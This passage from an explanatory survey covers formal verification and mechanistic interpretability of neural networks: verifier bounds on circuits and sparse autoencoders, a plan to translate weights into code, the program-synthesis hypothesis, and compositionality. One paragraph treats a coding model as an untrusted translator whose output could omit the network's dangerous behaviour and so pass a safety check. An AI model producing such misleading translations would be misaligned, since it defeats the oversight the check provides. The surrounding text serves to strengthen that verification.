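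Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds of the required kind for *circuits*, parts of a network that appear to produce a given behaviour on their own. They join the circuit and the full network into one larger network in which both receive the same input. A standard verifier then bounds the difference between their outputs over a range of inputs. In their experiments on image networks, circuits chosen by testing them on sample inputs stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input. A circuit is made of weights, not code, but the same construction should work for recovered code if the verifier can process it.

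*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applies this idea to single layers of language models, mainly GPT-2. Interpretability researchers often study a more readable substitute for part of a model. A *sparse autoencoder* rebuilds the model's internal state from a few active features, and a *transcoder* imitates an MLP layer in the same way. Ladner and Althoff use a verifier to compute an upper bound on the difference between the substitute and the original, and search for inputs where the difference is large to get a lower bound. Both bounds grow in later layers, so the difference is real and not just a result of loose analysis. Training one of the autoencoders with verification in mind cut its upper bound by about 90%.

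Ladner and Althoff also explain how bounds for single layers could combine. The verifier would check each block for a certain range of inputs, and the outputs of one block would have to lie within the range checked for the next, just as one program step's postcondition has to imply the next step's precondition. The ranges checked so far are too small. For example, the range for the autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2 would have to be about five times as large. They build the ranges around sampled internal states, so until the bounds for successive blocks fit together, nothing guarantees that the model's state stays inside those ranges.

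### Gélineau's plan to translate weights into code

Gélineau hopes to get around the wide ranges of attention layers by training a coding model to translate weights into code. The code would not have to be readable, so he expects that he can use synthetic training data. One could produce such data by generating programs and compiling them into weights with a compiler like Tracr, then train the model to reverse the compilation. Huang and colleagues cite several projects that have already recovered RASP programs from Tracr's output. A model trained on compiled weights might still struggle with weights from ordinary training, which look different.

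An existing program verifier would not be enough for his purpose because the analysis also has to guide training, as his modified backpropagation did for ranges.

Gélineau has not yet carried out the proposal. He has asked for at least $5,000 to rent processors, and ideally $160,000 to work on it full-time. He acknowledges that the translation may be too hard even for powerful coding models and that the resulting code may be useless for analysis.

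The code may also be wrong. The coding model is an untrusted producer, as in proof-carrying code, so someone has to show that its translation matches the network. Otherwise, a translation that left out the network's dangerous behaviour would pass the safety check. But bounding the difference between the code and the network requires analysing the original weights, including the attention layers, and Gélineau hopes to avoid that analysis. It may be easier if the code follows the network layer by layer, because a verifier could then compare small pieces.

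### Is there a program to recover?

These methods all assume that the weights contain something like a program. Some interpretability researchers think this is true of trained networks in general. According to the *program-synthesis hypothesis*, deep learning works because training is in effect a search for simple programs built from reusable parts.

The best evidence comes from small networks that learn addition on a clock face. At first the network memorises the sums in its training data and fails on all others. After much more training, it starts to get the others right. At about the same time, a new structure appears in its weights that places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles using trigonometric identities. Larger networks also contain some recognisable parts. In one image classifier, a detector for dog heads takes its input from detectors for eyes, snouts and fur.

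Such clear results are rare. Supporters of the hypothesis reply that researchers may be looking at the wrong level, since someone who examined a games console transistor by transistor wouldn't find the game's subroutines either. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. The supporters also acknowledge two unsolved problems:

- **Which program a set of weights contains.** Changing `<` to `>` produces a different program at once, whereas weights change gradually. One can move in small steps from weights that store a table of sums to weights that compute them with angles, and there is no obvious point at which the table stops and the algorithm starts. The outputs can't settle the matter, because a complete table and an algorithm give the same answers.
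- **How training could find the program.** Known methods that search explicitly for the simplest program that fits the data take exponential time or longer. Nobody has explained how small adjustments to weights could achieve something similar so quickly.

The opposite view is that much of a network's computation is entangled, with no clean internal interfaces at which to divide it. Huang and colleagues suggest this is true of the networks they could not decompile, though a network without a short RASP program may have a short program in some other language. They also doubt that a whole language model corresponds to a simple RASP program, but expect that it may contain small ones for particular tasks. Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use substitutes with separate features.

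The substitutes are also unstable. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, the 20 most active features often changed considerably. In the worst layer of GPT-2's autoencoder, the average overlap between the old and new sets was 0.27, where 1 would mean no change. Some of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of such cases.

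The evidence is consistent with networks containing both real algorithms and many irregular connections. For a checker, the irregular connections may be the greater obstacle. The transformers studied by Gross and colleagues contain a program that can be described in one sentence. Yet the short proofs guarantee only about 70% accuracy for models that are right 99.9% of the time, because the proofs must also cover everything in the weights that this description leaves out.

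### Syntactic and semantic compositionality

A network with no visible parts may still behave as if it had them. In *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, Duneau (2025) calls a model *syntactically compositional* if it first divides its input according to a grammar, then gives each piece a meaning and combines the meanings. A model is *semantically compositional* if it gives the same answers as some such procedure, whether or not anyone can find the pieces inside it.

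Duneau works with short stories such as "Alice moved to the park. Alice grabbed the milk." A syntactically compositional model has a separate trained component for each word, and the grammar determines how the components connect. A person can run the component for "grabbed" alone, or a fragment such as "to the park", and see what it does. An ordinary transformer gives an answer for the whole story, but it has no part that a person can identify in advance as the meaning of "grabbed".

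With the first kind, a checker could use the same method as for program text, testing each component against a specification once and then relying on it in every story. But someone would still have to write a specification for "grabbed", and each component is itself a trained network or quantum circuit.

The second kind would allow a different shortcut. Suppose the correct answers follow a grammar and we know that a model is semantically compositional for the same grammar. If the model is right on a set of stories that covers every word and rule, and the answers determine what each one contributes, then it is also right on every other story those words and rules can form. But it is hard to know that a model has this property. When we have a program's text, we can use semantic typing to prove facts about its behaviour, as RustBelt does for unsafe code. For a network without accessible parts,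 Duneau relies on tests with new combinations of familiar words, which can disprove the property but not prove it.
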